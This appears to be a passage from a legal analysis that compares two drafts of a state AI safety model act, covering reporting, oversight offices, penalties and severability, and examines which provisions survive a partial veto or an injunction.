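| 2. Definitions | "Regulator" means the commission in section 5 | "Regulator" means the office in section 5 or, if there is none, the attorney general |
| 3. Reports to the state | A yearly report, which developers also publish, covers both incidents and their opinion of their models' dangers | Developers report the facts of an incident to the regulator within 72 hours, in confidence |
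| 4. Published safety duties | Developers must correct every danger named in the section 3 report | (1) Developers publish their tests and controls. (2) They publish their assessment of the remaining dangers. (3) If a court blocks (2), they publish a list of tests and results |
| 5. Oversight | Five commissioners with fixed terms, three of them chosen by legislative leaders; one budget line pays for it | An office in an existing department, which can accept federal reports instead of state ones; developers' fees or other money pay for it |
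| 6. Whistleblowers | Protects employees who report to the commission | Protects employees who report to any public authority, and lets them sue |
| 7. Penalties | The attorney general can fine a developer that does not cure a violation under section 8 | The attorney general can fine a developer for violating section 3 or section 4; a prompt fix lowers the fine |
| 8. Cure period | 60 days, only for developers that have filed a complete section 3 report | 60 days for any violation that a developer can fix; expires after three years |
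| 9. Local rules | Bars all local AI safety rules | Bars local rules only on subjects covered by an enforceable state duty |
| 10. Severability | A general clause | Covers applications, and says that legislators want the rest even without section 4(2), 5 or 8 |

The fallback is in section 4 because the governor could veto section 10 by itself. The fee is in section 5 so that the governor cannot strike it and leave the office unfunded.

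| Event | What still operates in the weak draft | What still operates in the better draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governor vetoes section 5 | Publication, and the duty to correct dangers. Nobody receives the reports, and whistleblowers have no commission to report to. Developers may lose the cure period because they cannot file | Every duty on companies. The attorney general receives incident reports. The state loses the office and its fees, and companies lose the federal option |
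| Court blocks the published assessment | Little more than the commission, the whistleblower section and the ban on local rules | Incident reports, published tests and controls, the office, penalties and the cure period. The fallback list takes effect |
| Cure period is lost | The duties, but perhaps no power to fine anyone | Everything else, including lower fines for prompt fixes |
| Regulator loses its independence | A commission under the governor's control, or one with too few lawful members to act | Everything, because the office was never independent |

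In the weak draft, an injunction against the assessment does the most damage. The draft puts incidents and opinions in one report, so a judge may be unable to block one without the other. The duty to correct dangers and the cure period both depend on that report, so the injunction leaves the companies with almost no state duties and no local ones.

The better draft also has weaknesses. The substitute role for the attorney general limits the damage from a veto, but it makes the office easier to give up. A court might extend its reasoning about the assessment to the published tests and controls, or to the fallback. The office also answers to the governor from the start, so a governor who dislikes the law can tell it to do little. Other provisions can partly make up for this. New York's office must send its yearly report to the minority leaders of both legislative houses as well as to the governor,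 and the model act could copy that rule. The attorney general and the whistleblowers can also act without the office.

### Objections to these techniques

A broad severability clause may encourage careless drafting. If legislators expect courts to remove whatever is unlawful, they have less reason to avoid unlawful provisions, and companies have to guess what will be left. This was part of the reasoning against Texas's abortion clinic law in *Hellerstedt*. The criticism is fair when a clause is meant to save every possible application of a sweeping rule, but much weaker when the clause names three parts the law is likely to lose and sets out what legislators want in each case, because writing it requires them to think about what might fail.

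Courts may also disregard severability clauses. Washington's courts treat them only as evidence, and a federal judge refused to save California's deepfake law despite its clause. The better draft therefore relies mainly on structure. Separate subsections and a penalty clause that does not refer to the cure period would help even if a judge ignored section 10. A specific severability clause is still worth adding, since California's Supreme Court treated one as conclusive in the redevelopment case.

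A more serious objection is that bundling defeats the purpose of the veto. A separate opinion in *Lowry* argued that neither branch should be able to get around the constitution "by manipulating what constitutes a section". That is a persuasive argument against hiding an office in a tax section. A fair test is whether a drafter would put the two provisions together if the governor had no partial veto. The office and its power to accept federal reports would pass this test, because the same staff would read both kinds of report. But legislators could not protect every oversight body this way. A task force that only writes recommendations has few powers to bundle with it, and a governor should probably be free to reject it.

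The parts of a law that survive may be worse than no law. A ban on local rules can outlast the duties that justified it, and companies can face full penalties without the cure period they were promised. A published framework may also reassure the public when nobody is checking it. Drafters can address the first two problems by making the ban inseverable from those duties and setting lower fines for violations that are fixed promptly. The third is harder to solve through drafting. Legislators who think a duty is useless without an office to check it should tie the two together with an inseverability clause and accept that they may lose both. That choice would rarely make sense for incident reports and whistleblower protections, because even an understaffed attorney general can act on a report of serious harm, and an employee can go to court without a regulator.
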